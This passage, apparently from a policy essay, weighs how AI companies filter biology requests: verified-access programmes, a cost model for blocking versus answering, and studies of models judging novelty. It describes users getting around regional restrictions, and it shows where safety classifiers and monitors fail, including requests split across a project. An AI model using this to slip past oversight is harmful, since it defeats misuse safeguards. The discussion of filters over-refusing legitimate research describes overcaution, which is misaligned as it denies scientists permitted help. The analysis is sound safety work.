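Critics can also say that a blocked idea is seldom lost. The scientist can ask a colleague, wait for a better filter or work the problem out herself. The anonymous biologist's own post supports this point, because it stresses how often people make the same discovery independently. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult separately discovered the modern process for making aluminium in 1886. If inventions tend to appear once their prerequisites exist, somebody else will probably have the blocked idea before long. However, the same is true of dangerous ideas, so the argument also weakens the case for strictness.

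A short delay may hardly matter in a long project. Drug development in the US typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, so a one-month delay adds less than 1%. Anthropic argues that its broad filter reduced delay overall, since the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months.

A fallback also hinders users less than a refusal. In the protein test, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs worked, compared with 26.7% of Mythos Preview's under the same conditions. A scientist whose request goes to a weaker model may lose little, if that model's filters let it answer. But if the weaker model is nearly as good, the fallback also provides little protection. The gap between Fable 5 and its fallback, Opus 5, could be larger.

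Delay does more harm during an outbreak, when a month can mean many more infections. It also does more harm to people with few alternatives. A scientist at a large drug company can ask an expert colleague, and may get trusted access before other researchers do. OpenAI initially offered GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, only to corporate customers in the United States, which would have excluded a university laboratory in Nigeria.

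## The case for judging consequences and users instead

People who hold the third view think novelty is only a proxy for what matters: how bad the outcome could be, how specific the help is and who is asking. Car insurers similarly use age as a rough guide when they charge young drivers more, because they cannot observe how anyone drives. If a customer agrees to fit a device that records her speed and braking, the insurer learns much less from her age.

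Novelty is a rough guide to danger. The chemist's enzyme is new to the world, but blocking it protects nobody. Sarin is almost ninety years old, and a model that coached a beginner through making it would still be dangerous. A rule of being stricter with new content would make the filter too strict with the enzyme and too lenient with sarin. Being more lenient with new content would help in both cases, but only by luck, because that rule would make the filter too strict with a textbook question about vaccines and too lenient with a design for an entirely new weapon. The enzyme and the vaccine question differ from sarin and the new weapon in what somebody could do with the answer.

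The better arguments for strictness and for leniency are already about consequences. Supporters of the third view accept those arguments but want the company to estimate availability, defences and benefits directly. If the company rates a request as twice as dangerous because the user could not get the answer elsewhere, then doubles the rating again because the answer is new, it has counted the same reason twice.

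Specificity is harder to use than it looks, because how much a vague answer helps depends on who reads it. A general account of why proteins fall apart in warm water is less useful to anyone than a finished design, so a filter can usually apply less scrutiny to it. But Bostrom's point about hazardous ideas still applies, since a skilled team may need only one sentence.

Institutions outside the AI companies have adopted parts of this view. The US government's 2026 policy on high-risk research focuses on outcomes. BioTIER, a test of over-refusal, sorts biology requests into tiers of risk, but neither it nor the policy gives a filter a way to identify who is asking.

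### Sorting content and checking credentials

The same biology question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A filter can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but users can claim to be anybody. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes also using evidence from outside the chat that is hard to fake, such as an identity document, a university post or a government certificate.

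The developer asks experts to sort sensitive content into categories by field and risk, then decides what a user must prove to receive content in each one. In Wybitul's example for research on pathogens, basic knowledge is open to everyone, common gene-editing methods require an identity check, and detailed questions about the surfaces of viruses require a biosafety certificate. Most content in other fields would need no check.

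While the model writes, a classifier looks for content in the restricted categories. If it finds any, the system looks up whether the user has the required credential. If the classifier is confident and the credential is missing, the system refuses and tells the user which check would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system doesn't have to refuse automatically. It can let the model finish, keep fuller records and review the answer before showing it.

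Under this scheme, the chemist's category would depend on what enzyme work can do, whether or not anyone has published her protein. At worst she might have to show her passport. Wybitul estimates that commercial identity verification services cost under $2 per user.

Sorting the content is the difficult part. Existing schemes such as biosafety levels mostly classify whole organisms, while people ask models about small pieces of a project. Experts would have to break each dangerous project into pieces and judge how often each piece serves harmless work. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some reason to think this is possible, because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. But Wybitul concedes that some projects may consist entirely of pieces that ordinary researchers need. When he wrote, no one had shown that a classifier could reliably sort answers into such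 categories.

Wybitul argues that the scheme can reduce over-refusal but not increase it if a company asks for credentials only where its filter would have refused anyway. A scientist who does not want to be checked gets the same refusal as before, and one who passes gets an answer. This holds as long as attackers cannot pass too. Asking for credentials where filters now answer freely would burden people who have no trouble today. Wybitul estimates that, as an upper limit, requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries.

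That figure has the same weakness as a filter tuned on everyday chats. It is an average over all users, and for a virologist the share could be nearly every question she asks at work. However, she would need to be verified only once, so she might lose a few weeks to paperwork but would not lose the model's help permanently.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer verified users

The companies have built simpler versions of this. They mostly check an organisation once and then give its staff a different model or looser safeguards, instead of requiring a matching credential for each category of content.

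The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable because anyone can use it. The 5.2 versions follow the same pattern. Life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic describes those who get it only as "vetted organizations".

In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development while the company set up an access programme with the US government. The programme had its first participants by then. The same announcement offered 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions to scientists worldwide. To get them, the head of a laboratory had to prove that they held a position at an academic or nonprofit institution. That proof did not qualify them for looser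 filters, so biologists and chemists with these subscriptions were still limited to the weaker Opus models.

Anthropic's benchmark results give some idea of what Mythos users gain. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. For protein design, Anthropic reports only the Mythos score. The looser version therefore seems to make little difference to much of science, but a large difference to people like our chemist.

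Anthropic's usage policy still forbids everyone, including Mythos users, from developing weapons. The company also monitors what Mythos users do, so it keeps their data for 30 days by default. This could bother a chemist with an unpublished and perhaps patentable protein. Anthropic plans an alternative that would run the automated monitoring on data in the customer's own storage.

OpenAI has several programmes, and the table draws on its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* and *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

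| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | OpenAI's general models, for the work they described when applying |
| GPT-Rosalind, Discovery tier | Organisations with a business agreement | A biology model for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments |
| GPT-Rosalind, Research tier | Organisations that pass a further review | Models for frontier biology, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
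| Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and smaller commercial teams | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects |

In *Request access*, OpenAI asks applicants for GPT-Rosalind to have research with a clear public benefit, a named person responsible for safety, and tight control over which employees can use the model. The person applying must also show government identification.

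These checks replace much of the usual filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries" and does not run the automated monitors that would normally block an unsafe answer as the model writes it. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also looks for activity that doesn't match the customer's approved purpose, and can restrict or withdraw access. Much of the control therefore comes after the user already has the answer.

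Rosalind Biodefense applies the argument that defences are new content too. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists among the first participants Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA and wants to catch dangerous ones even when the design is new. OpenAI is also giving selected US government bodies and allied partners access for public health and biodefence.

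None of these programmes has a criterion for whether an applicant's research is new. The distinction between OpenAI's Discovery and Research tiers comes closest, since "everyday" work needs less vetting than "frontier" work. But OpenAI assigns the tier once for each organisation, so a researcher with Research access does not have to justify working on each unfamiliar protein.

### Who can get verified

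Verification suits organisations that already have lawyers and security staff. OpenAI asks customers in its general biology programme to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who monitors those risks. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if somebody uses the access in breach of the terms, unless they are a government body that cannot legally agree to this. A drug company can sign these terms without much trouble, but a university group of five people may need months to find someone with the authority to sign them.

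Access also depends on the user's location. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* listed Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, all large companies, among the first customers of a model that OpenAI initially offered only in the United States. OpenAI's special plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applications globally, so the Lassa vaccine researcher could at least apply there.

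Wybitul recognises that a credential may not exist in some countries. He suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand in the meantime. Manual approval could help a good deal, although the developers' staff would have to judge unfamiliar laboratories.

The best reply to the fairness objection is that a scientist who cannot get verified is no worse off than under a filter with no exemptions, provided the company does not keep the general filter stricter because professionals have another way in. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In August it relaxed Fable's filter for students and patients but kept professional biology blocked while it built the access programme. An unverified laboratory can also fall behind a verified competitor that reaches the same result first, even if its own access has not changed.

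### What a credential leaves out

A credential can show that someone is a scientist but not what they intend to do. Bruce Ivins's job at a US Army biodefence laboratory would have made him an excellent candidate for trusted access, yet the FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter.

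Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Some studied dangerous viruses and others toxins. Most of the projects were linked to state institutions or state research programmes, and the users had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions.

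Anthropic's filter performed very differently from case to case. In one of the virus cases, it blocked the requests that first drew the company's attention. In another, it left the researcher with only Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited help. In the two toxin cases, it let most of the work through. Anthropic says it intended this, because the filter was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

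The toxin cases give some support to stricter filtering of new content, since a filter aimed at known threats did not stop work on possible new ones. But a filter strict enough to stop that work would also have stopped people looking for new painkillers. Anthropic argues instead that only trusted users should get the most advanced biological help, because a classifier cannot reliably tell what a user intends in such technical work. It would still use filters to guard the most dangerous content.

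The cases do not support the conclusion well enough. These users were real scientists, so checking their profession would have confirmed what they said about themselves. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a scientist could pass an identity check and answer every question about her purpose honestly.

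Verification can still help a company learn which institution is behind the work. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic investigated further partly because the research was planned for a military institute. A company that knows its customers can also compare months of their activity with their stated purpose, and knows whose access to cut off. Anthropic therefore wants retained data and information about accounts and institutions, not just credentials.

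How well verifying users works depends on the attacker. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's main threat as lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Verification should work well against a lone amateur, because no laboratory will vouch for him, but badly against a state, which can give its own scientists genuine posts and certificates. A company can refuse whole countries or institutions, but most of the people it turns away will be harmless. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

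The report also comes from an interested party. Anthropic chose the cases, withheld many details and sells the verified access it recommends. Outside experts saw the report before publication, and one of them said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody knows whether the research "was meant to be weaponised". The cases are good evidence that intent is hard to determine with filters, but they do not show that vetting users would have determined it correctly.

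### Dangers that fit no category

Wybitul's categories depend on experts who can say in advance which knowledge is dangerous. If nobody has foreseen a danger, no category covers it, and the system will treat the content as ordinary. Checking the user does not help either, because she may not have foreseen the danger herself.

In 1928, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed a chlorofluorocarbon for refrigerators that, unlike the refrigerants it was meant to replace, did not poison people or catch fire. Anyone judging the likely consequences and the people involved would have approved the work. But in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

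Novelty still matters when judging consequences, because it is a sign that an estimate of them may be wrong. A judgement that a compound is harmless deserves more confidence after fifty years of use than after a week. Anyone who ignores novelty altogether has to explain why a filter should give both judgements equal weight.

A company can avoid judging novelty by using broad categories. It could require verification for all advanced work in a field where disasters are possible, whether or not anybody can name a particular danger. Fable's block on professional biology already works roughly like this. The block covers unforeseen dangers within biology, but it burdens the whole field and would miss a danger from a field that seems as harmless as refrigeration.

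Another option is to review unfamiliar requests more closely without holding them to a stricter standard, which would extend Wybitul's treatment of uncertain cases to unfamiliar ones. The system would answer the chemist, keep fuller records and perhaps ask a specialist to take a second look. This concedes that novelty is relevant but still doesn't treat it as a reason to refuse.

A second look can miss dangers that nobody knows to check for. In 1928, it would probably have confirmed that the new refrigerant was safe to breathe without considering the upper atmosphere. Blocking every new compound until it passed safety tests would have done little better, because this one would have passed. Records could be more useful, since a company could use them to trace who had received an answer once the danger became clear. With data stored for 30 days, that works only if the danger becomes clear within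 a month.

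## A worked calculation of what the disagreement turns on

Supporters of stricter scrutiny and supporters of more lenient scrutiny both rely on the fact that a user cannot get novel help anywhere else. A small calculation shows how much follows from that fact. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

Suppose a company is deciding how its filter should treat questions about fungi that attack crops. Nearly everyone who asks is a plant breeder or a farmer, but a very few people want to ruin a harvest, and the filter can't tell them apart. The choice depends on four quantities:

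- *p* is the chance that a request serves harm.
- *h* is the average harm from giving a malicious user help that he could get nowhere else.
- *b* is the average benefit from giving a legitimate user help that she could get nowhere else.
- *a* is the share of the help that the user could not get elsewhere. It is close to 0 for a page from a handbook and close to 1 for advice on a fungus that nobody has described.

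Answering is a mistake only if the user is malicious, so it costs *p·a·h* on average. Blocking is a mistake only if the user is legitimate, so it costs (1−*p*)*·a·b*. The filter should therefore block when

*p·a·h* > (1−*p*)*·a·b*

Since *a* appears on both sides, it cancels, which leaves *p*·*h* > (1−*p*)·*b*. If help is hard to find elsewhere, answering an attacker and refusing a breeder are both worse by the same factor, so novelty alone does not change whether to block. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general rule that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves any classifier's best decision unchanged.

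Let *b*, the value of one fully helpful answer to a breeder, be 1, and let *h* be 10,000. That value of *h* would fit an answer that gives an attacker an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster as bad as the loss of 10 million such helpful answers. If *p* is 1 in 50,000, then *p·h* is 0.2 and (1−*p*)*·b* is almost 1, so the filter should allow the answer, whether the content is old or new. It should block the answer only if more than about 1 in 10,000 requests were malicious.

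Anthropic recommends similar reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants the model itself to behave. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose a response that works as a policy for all of them. Anthropic also says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. By the calculation above, declining is right in that case only if *h* is at least about a million times *b*.

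### Counting availability on one side only

Availability cancels out only if it is applied to both mistakes, and people often apply it only to the harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examines how much risk openly released models add beyond existing technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on this "marginal risk". Marginal risk is a sensible measure of how dangerous a technology is, but a decision to block also needs to account for the marginal benefit. Anthropic tells Claude to give a harm less weight if the information is freely available, but its list of benefits has no matching discount.

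A company that discounted only the harm would compare *p·a·h* with (1−*p*)*·b*. New content would then look worse than old content only because the company had left out half of the adjustment. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, avoid this. They rate requests about computer security on five properties, including how much expertise a correct answer would show. They count more expertise as more help to an attacker, but also as more help to a defender who lacks it.

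The cancellation is also of little use for content available everywhere. If *a* is 0, both costs are 0 and the calculation doesn't settle whether to answer. The decision then depends on small inconveniences unrelated to lost help, such as a pupil's annoyance at having to look something up, and these favour answering.

### When a closer look pays

Novelty does change how much a mistake costs, and therefore how much a company should spend on avoiding one. If the company picks the cheaper of answering and blocking, it still loses *a*·min(*p·h*, (1−*p*)*·b*) per request on average, where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. An accurate review would prevent that loss. If a review costs *k*, it pays when

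*a*·min(*p·h*, (1−*p*)*·b*) > *k*

The table uses a review cost of 0.05, a twentieth of the value of a fully helpful answer.

| Content | *h* | *a* | Cost of answering | Cost of blocking | Better default | Most a review can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in handbooks | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Answer | 0.01 |
| Mostly new | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 | Answer | 0.18 |
| Mostly new, no countermeasure | 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.90 | Block | 0.90 |

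For the handbook content, the burden of a review is five times its potential benefit, while for the new content it is less than a third of the benefit. The filter answers by default in both cases, so novelty justifies more scrutiny without making the filter stricter. With these numbers, a review becomes worthwhile once *a* exceeds 0.25.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains Chow's rule, the 1970 idea behind two-stage filters. If passing a case to the second check is a fifth as bad as making an error, the filter should accept the classifier's answer when it is more than 80% likely to be correct and pass on the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two cut-offs. Only cases that score between them go to the second check, so moving the cut-offs further apart uses more computing.

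Novelty widens that middle band. When *a* is 0.9 and *h* is 10,000, an accurate review is worthwhile for any request whose chance of being malicious lies between 1 in 180,000 and about 94%. When *a* is 0.05, the band disappears, because the loss from a mistake about even the most doubtful request is too small to justify a review.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the more general rule for a system that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. A case should go to a reviewer only if the expected cost of the system's error is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors.

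Among a million requests about new fungi, 20 of them malicious, a reviewer who judges 95% of each kind correctly would stop 19 attackers and wrongly refuse about 50,000 breeders. The review is still worthwhile, because each attacker counts as much as 10,000 breeders. After allowing for *a*, it saves about 0.13 per request, compared with its cost of 0.05. At 85% accuracy, it would save only about 0.02. It breaks even at about 88%.

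This matters for new content because reviewers may know less about it. Yu and colleagues added a rule that treats the system as at least 50% likely to be wrong whenever the data look unfamiliar. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, the rule sent every case to review. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. The same arithmetic applies to fungi.

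Reviewing requests one at a time can also hide the danger. Suppose a project consists of 100 requests, each with a hundredth of the total harm and benefit. Reviewing one request could save only about 0.002, so the company would review none of them. Reviewing the whole account once could save 0.18. Common Dreams quotes a similar point from Anthropic's September threat report, that interactions that look beneficial one by one can "provide clear warning signs of misuse" when someone analyses them together.

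### A tenfold increase in harm

The last row of the table describes a fungus for which growers have no resistant variety and no effective spray, so *h* is ten times as high. This makes *p·h* equal to 2, which is more than (1−*p*)*·b*, so blocking is the better default. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5.

The change comes from the increase in *h*, not in *a*. If an old disease were equally hard to stop, the filter should block handbook content about it too. Blocking by default also changes the purpose of a review from catching attackers to getting answers to breeders who would otherwise be refused.

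Checking users can have the same effect. If only 1 in 500,000 requests from verified breeders is malicious, *p·h* falls back to 0.2 and the filter should allow them, even about the fungus with no countermeasure. This is the strongest argument for trusted access, though it assumes the checks make malicious requests ten times rarer.

Nobody knows whether a tenfold increase is realistic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the expected yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. The central estimate is 14,000 if AI could coach them through the laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards. It rises to 50,000, about 3.6 times as many, if AI also helped to identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic. An increase of that size would raise *p·h* from 0.2 to about 0.7, not quite enough to make blocking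 the better default. The comparison is rough because Righetti's figures describe the whole world rather than single requests, and the larger one also covers AI that spreads existing sensitive information.

### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation holds only if attackers and legitimate users have equally good alternatives, and often they do not. An amateur attacker can't ask a colleague for help, while a breeder at a large seed company can. If *a* is 0.9 for the attacker and 0.15 for the breeder, the loss is 0.18 from answering and 0.15 from blocking, so the filter should block. But if the breeder works alone in a country with few specialists and the attacker works for a state with its own experts, the values of *a* swap, and the loss is 0.03 from answering and 0.90 from blocking. Unequal alternatives can therefore favour strictness or leniency, and they support the third position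 better because it takes into account who the user is.

Linder and colleagues note that in computer security, a few highly capable attackers cause much of the harm, while many users share the benefits. These attackers presumably have good alternatives, which favours leniency, but they can also do more damage with an answer.

A company can accidentally create a difference between attackers and scientists by using a different baseline for each. Elkan warns that people easily make this mistake when they measure missed opportunities. OpenAI compares the help its models give attackers with the tools available in 2021. Suppose it compared the help they give scientists with today's tools, including rival models. Scientists would then seem to have better alternatives than attackers, and the calculation would favour blocking only because the two baselines had different dates.

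OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. In the calculation, such a release lowers *a* for everyone who can use the rival's model. That is a reason to spend less on review but not, on its own, to switch from blocking to answering.

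*h* can also be higher for new threats because defences don't exist yet, which favours strictness. But some new content has an unusually high *b*, such as work on the first treatment for a disease. If both rise tenfold, answering is again the better default.

Uncertainty about *h* favours strictness too, even if nobody expects new content to be worse. Suppose the company thinks *h* is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000, ten times below or above the original figure. The high estimate pulls the average up to 50,500, which makes *p·h* 1.01, just enough to justify blocking. However, the value of research is also uncertain, and a few discoveries are worth far more than the rest. If *b* were equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, its average would be about 5, which would justify answering. Uncertainty therefore favours strictness only when the harm is more uncertain than the benefit.

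The real uncertainty is larger than in this example. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to estimate the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. After a laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI, the median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities.

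Finally, a company can reverse a block but not an answer. Suppose it expects to learn within a year how to recognise the dangerous requests, and breeders would lose a tenth of the benefit by waiting. The loss from waiting is then 0.1*a*, compared with 0.2*a* from answering now and about 1*a* from blocking permanently. If breeders would lose more than a fifth of the benefit by waiting, the company should answer now. This supports only temporary strictness, and only if somebody returns to the blocked requests.

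### Four factual questions

The calculation cannot supply its own numbers. Which position comes out ahead depends largely on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Can filters recognise novelty? If they can't, a company has no way to reserve its reviews for the content where *a* is high.
2. Has reviewing new findings worked? Review pays only if the reviewers are accurate enough about things that nobody has seen before.
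3. Do filters wrongly block research? If they often do, the benefits lost to blocking are a real cost and not just a theoretical one.
4. Does AI help more with new threats than with known ones? If it does, the harm from answering may rise faster with novelty than the benefit, and *a* no longer cancels.

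## Whether a filter can tell that content is new

A company can treat new content differently only if its filter can tell which content is new. It is harder to prove that something is new than that it is old. Finding a comedian's joke in a Victorian newspaper proves that it is old, but proving that it is new would mean searching every newspaper, diary and pub conversation and finding nothing. A filter faces the same difficulty and usually has only a few seconds to decide.

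### Four kinds of check

Companies can build filters from four kinds of check. All four look for danger rather than novelty, so they handle unfamiliar content differently.

| Check | How it decides | A harmless new enzyme | A new danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of named dangers | Looks for names on the list | Passes | Passes until somebody adds it |
| Similarity to listed items | Measures how close the content is to anything on the list | Passes unless it resembles a listed item | Stopped only if it resembles a listed item |
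| Trained classifier | Scores features it learned from examples | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |
| Model that reasons about consequences | Works out what somebody could do with the answer | Passes if the model understands the enzyme | Stopped if the model foresees the harm |

A list is easy to inspect and correct, but it cannot cover a danger that nobody has named. It can also block harmless work that contains words on the list. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test that includes 61 tasks adapted from published research, points out that routine biology often contains language about viruses or toxins that may trigger keyword-based safeguards.

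Developers can list dangerous activities instead of the names of pathogens. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of refusals, sorts biology into themes, and some of its questions are written so that spotting a pathogen's name would not be enough. US research policy has also moved from relying on a limited list of pathogens towards considering possible consequences, as Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. But themes go out of date too. Marshall and colleagues call theirs a snapshot that will need periodic review as new risks emerge, and they warn that companies with uniform safeguards could share blind spots.

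Similarity checks extend a list to near relatives of the items on it, such as a close chemical cousin of a banned drug. They can't detect novelty, because familiar content can also be far from everything listed. A recipe for leek soup, for example, is far from every nerve agent. To measure novelty, the system would have to compare content with everything people already know, and it would still have trouble with rewording. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, explain that methods based on shared words miss old ideas in new language. Methods that convert a text's meaning into numbers do better, but their comparisons remain fairly superficial.

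A model that reasons about consequences does not need an earlier example to recognize a hazard. It could work out that a substance nobody has made would be poisonous, and in some tests models spot more hazards when they are allowed to reason. But the model has to know the subject well, and it is likely to know least about the newest parts of it. Combining checks helps if they make different mistakes. Anthropic found that a check on its model's internal activity seemed to catch things that a separate classifier missed, and vice versa.

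### Content unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the examples a classifier learned from and the cases it is used on later. Suppose somebody trains a classifier on photographs of Scottish mushrooms to tell poisonous ones from edible ones, and a hiker then uses it in Japan. In Scotland, a large red cap usually means fly agaric, which is poisonous, so the classifier may reject the tamagotake, a red mushroom that people in Japan eat (a false positive). It may also accept the tsukiyotake, a poisonous Japanese species, because it looks rather like the edible oyster mushroom (a miss). A hiker who knows only that a mushroom is unfamiliar can't tell which mistake to expect.

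The classifier may also be very confident when it is wrong. Many simple classifiers add up the evidence for danger and convert the total, *t*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). A total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of 4 gives 98%. If no training example had a total above 2, the 98% rests only on the assumption that the formula still holds for higher totals. A filter that sends only middling scores to a second check would not send content that scored 98%.

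Developers who want to catch unfamiliar content therefore need to measure unfamiliarity separately, for example by calculating a request's distance from the nearest training examples. This can show that content is new to the filter, but not that it is new to the world. The chemist's unpublished enzyme and the museum conservator's seventeenth-century ink recipe might both be far from those examples, though only the enzyme is new. Such a measure can also flag too much, as when the river-temperature system sent every case from ten new stations to review.

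### Asking a model whether an idea is new

A company could instead ask a language model whether an idea is new. Most research on this comes from people who build AI systems to propose scientific ideas and need a way to discard the unoriginal ones.

Schopf and Färber collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. Expert reviewers had already rated the papers' novelty. The researchers kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed, and converted the ratings to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). They then gave seven models the ideas in the test set, with summaries of related papers, and asked them to rate each idea's novelty and give a reason.

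The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each of the five ratings equal weight. Random guessing would have scored about 18, given how the experts' ratings were distributed. GPT-5's ratings were wrong by 0.93 points on average, while a model that answered 3 every time would have been wrong by only 0.86. None of the seven models correctly identified any idea as "not novel". However, their reasons often matched the experts', so a reviewer who read only the explanations might trust the ratings too much.

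Newer models did no better on the same test. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, report scores of 15 to 17 for six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models tended to give ratings near the middle of the scale even when their own reasoning supported a different rating. The researchers then trained a small classifier to read the novelty rating from a model's internal activity just after it finished reasoning. This raised the scores of nine openly available models to between 20 and 25, which is still poor.

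Models judge novelty better when the difference in originality is larger. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) compared highly rated ICLR papers whose reviewers praised their originality with poorly rated papers whose reviewers disputed it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of six models, scored 80.5 out of 100 at deciding whether single ideas were novel. It scored 88.9 when ideas written by an older AI model replaced the unoriginal human ones.

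But small changes to the instructions had large effects. In one test, the models had to choose the more novel of two ideas, one from a highly rated paper and one written by AI. When the researchers removed a statement that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points. When both ideas were human-written, the same change had moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who tested both models only on human ideas would have wrongly expected GPT-5.4 to be the steadier judge when one idea was AI-written. This is another example of distribution shift, which matters for filters because much of what they check is AI-written.

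Models can also rate AI-written ideas as more novel than people do. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that models rated AI-written research questions as highly novel and preferred them to questions from real papers, but experts in the field sharply disagreed.

Access to earlier work does not reliably help a model judge novelty. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave models five summaries of related papers, some improved and others changed little. In one case, a model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, then reversed its judgment after reading separate papers about each concept. In another, a model identified an idea as a mixture of known parts, then called it novel because the five papers did not contain it. A newer model with unlimited web searches cost ten times as much as Claude Opus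 4.6 with five summaries and scored 11 points lower.

These studies cover machine learning, not biology, and none of them tests the strongest models of late 2026. Novelty is also partly a matter of opinion, even among experts. But a filter that cannot reliably recognise unoriginal ideas would apply a rule meant for new content to a lot of old content.

### Copies that look new

Experts can mistake old ideas for new ones. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human-written ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents, most of them produced with the method Si's team used, but told them to assume the documents were copied and look for the source.

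The experts judged that 18 of the 50 proposals copied earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. The original authors confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of all the proposals, and those in the other six could not be reached. One proposal renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph" but otherwise matched a published method step by step. The system that generated most of the proposals had a built-in check for copying, which discards only about 1% of the system's output. Telling the experts to expect copying may have made them too suspicious, and in four cases the original authors lowered the similarity score by at least two points. The 24% figure already reflects those corrections.

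Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated detectors on 480 proposals that they had copied from published papers with GPT-4o. A model given both the copy and its source recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When models had to search for the source, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. The academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies they received.

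The models were good at comparing two texts but much worse at finding the right text to compare. A safety filter has to find the source itself, which is the harder task. If it mistakes a copy for something new, a rule that is stricter on new content may block an answer that is already in a journal, while a rule that is more lenient on new content may make an exception for an idea that has no new value.

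### Mirror life before official lists named it

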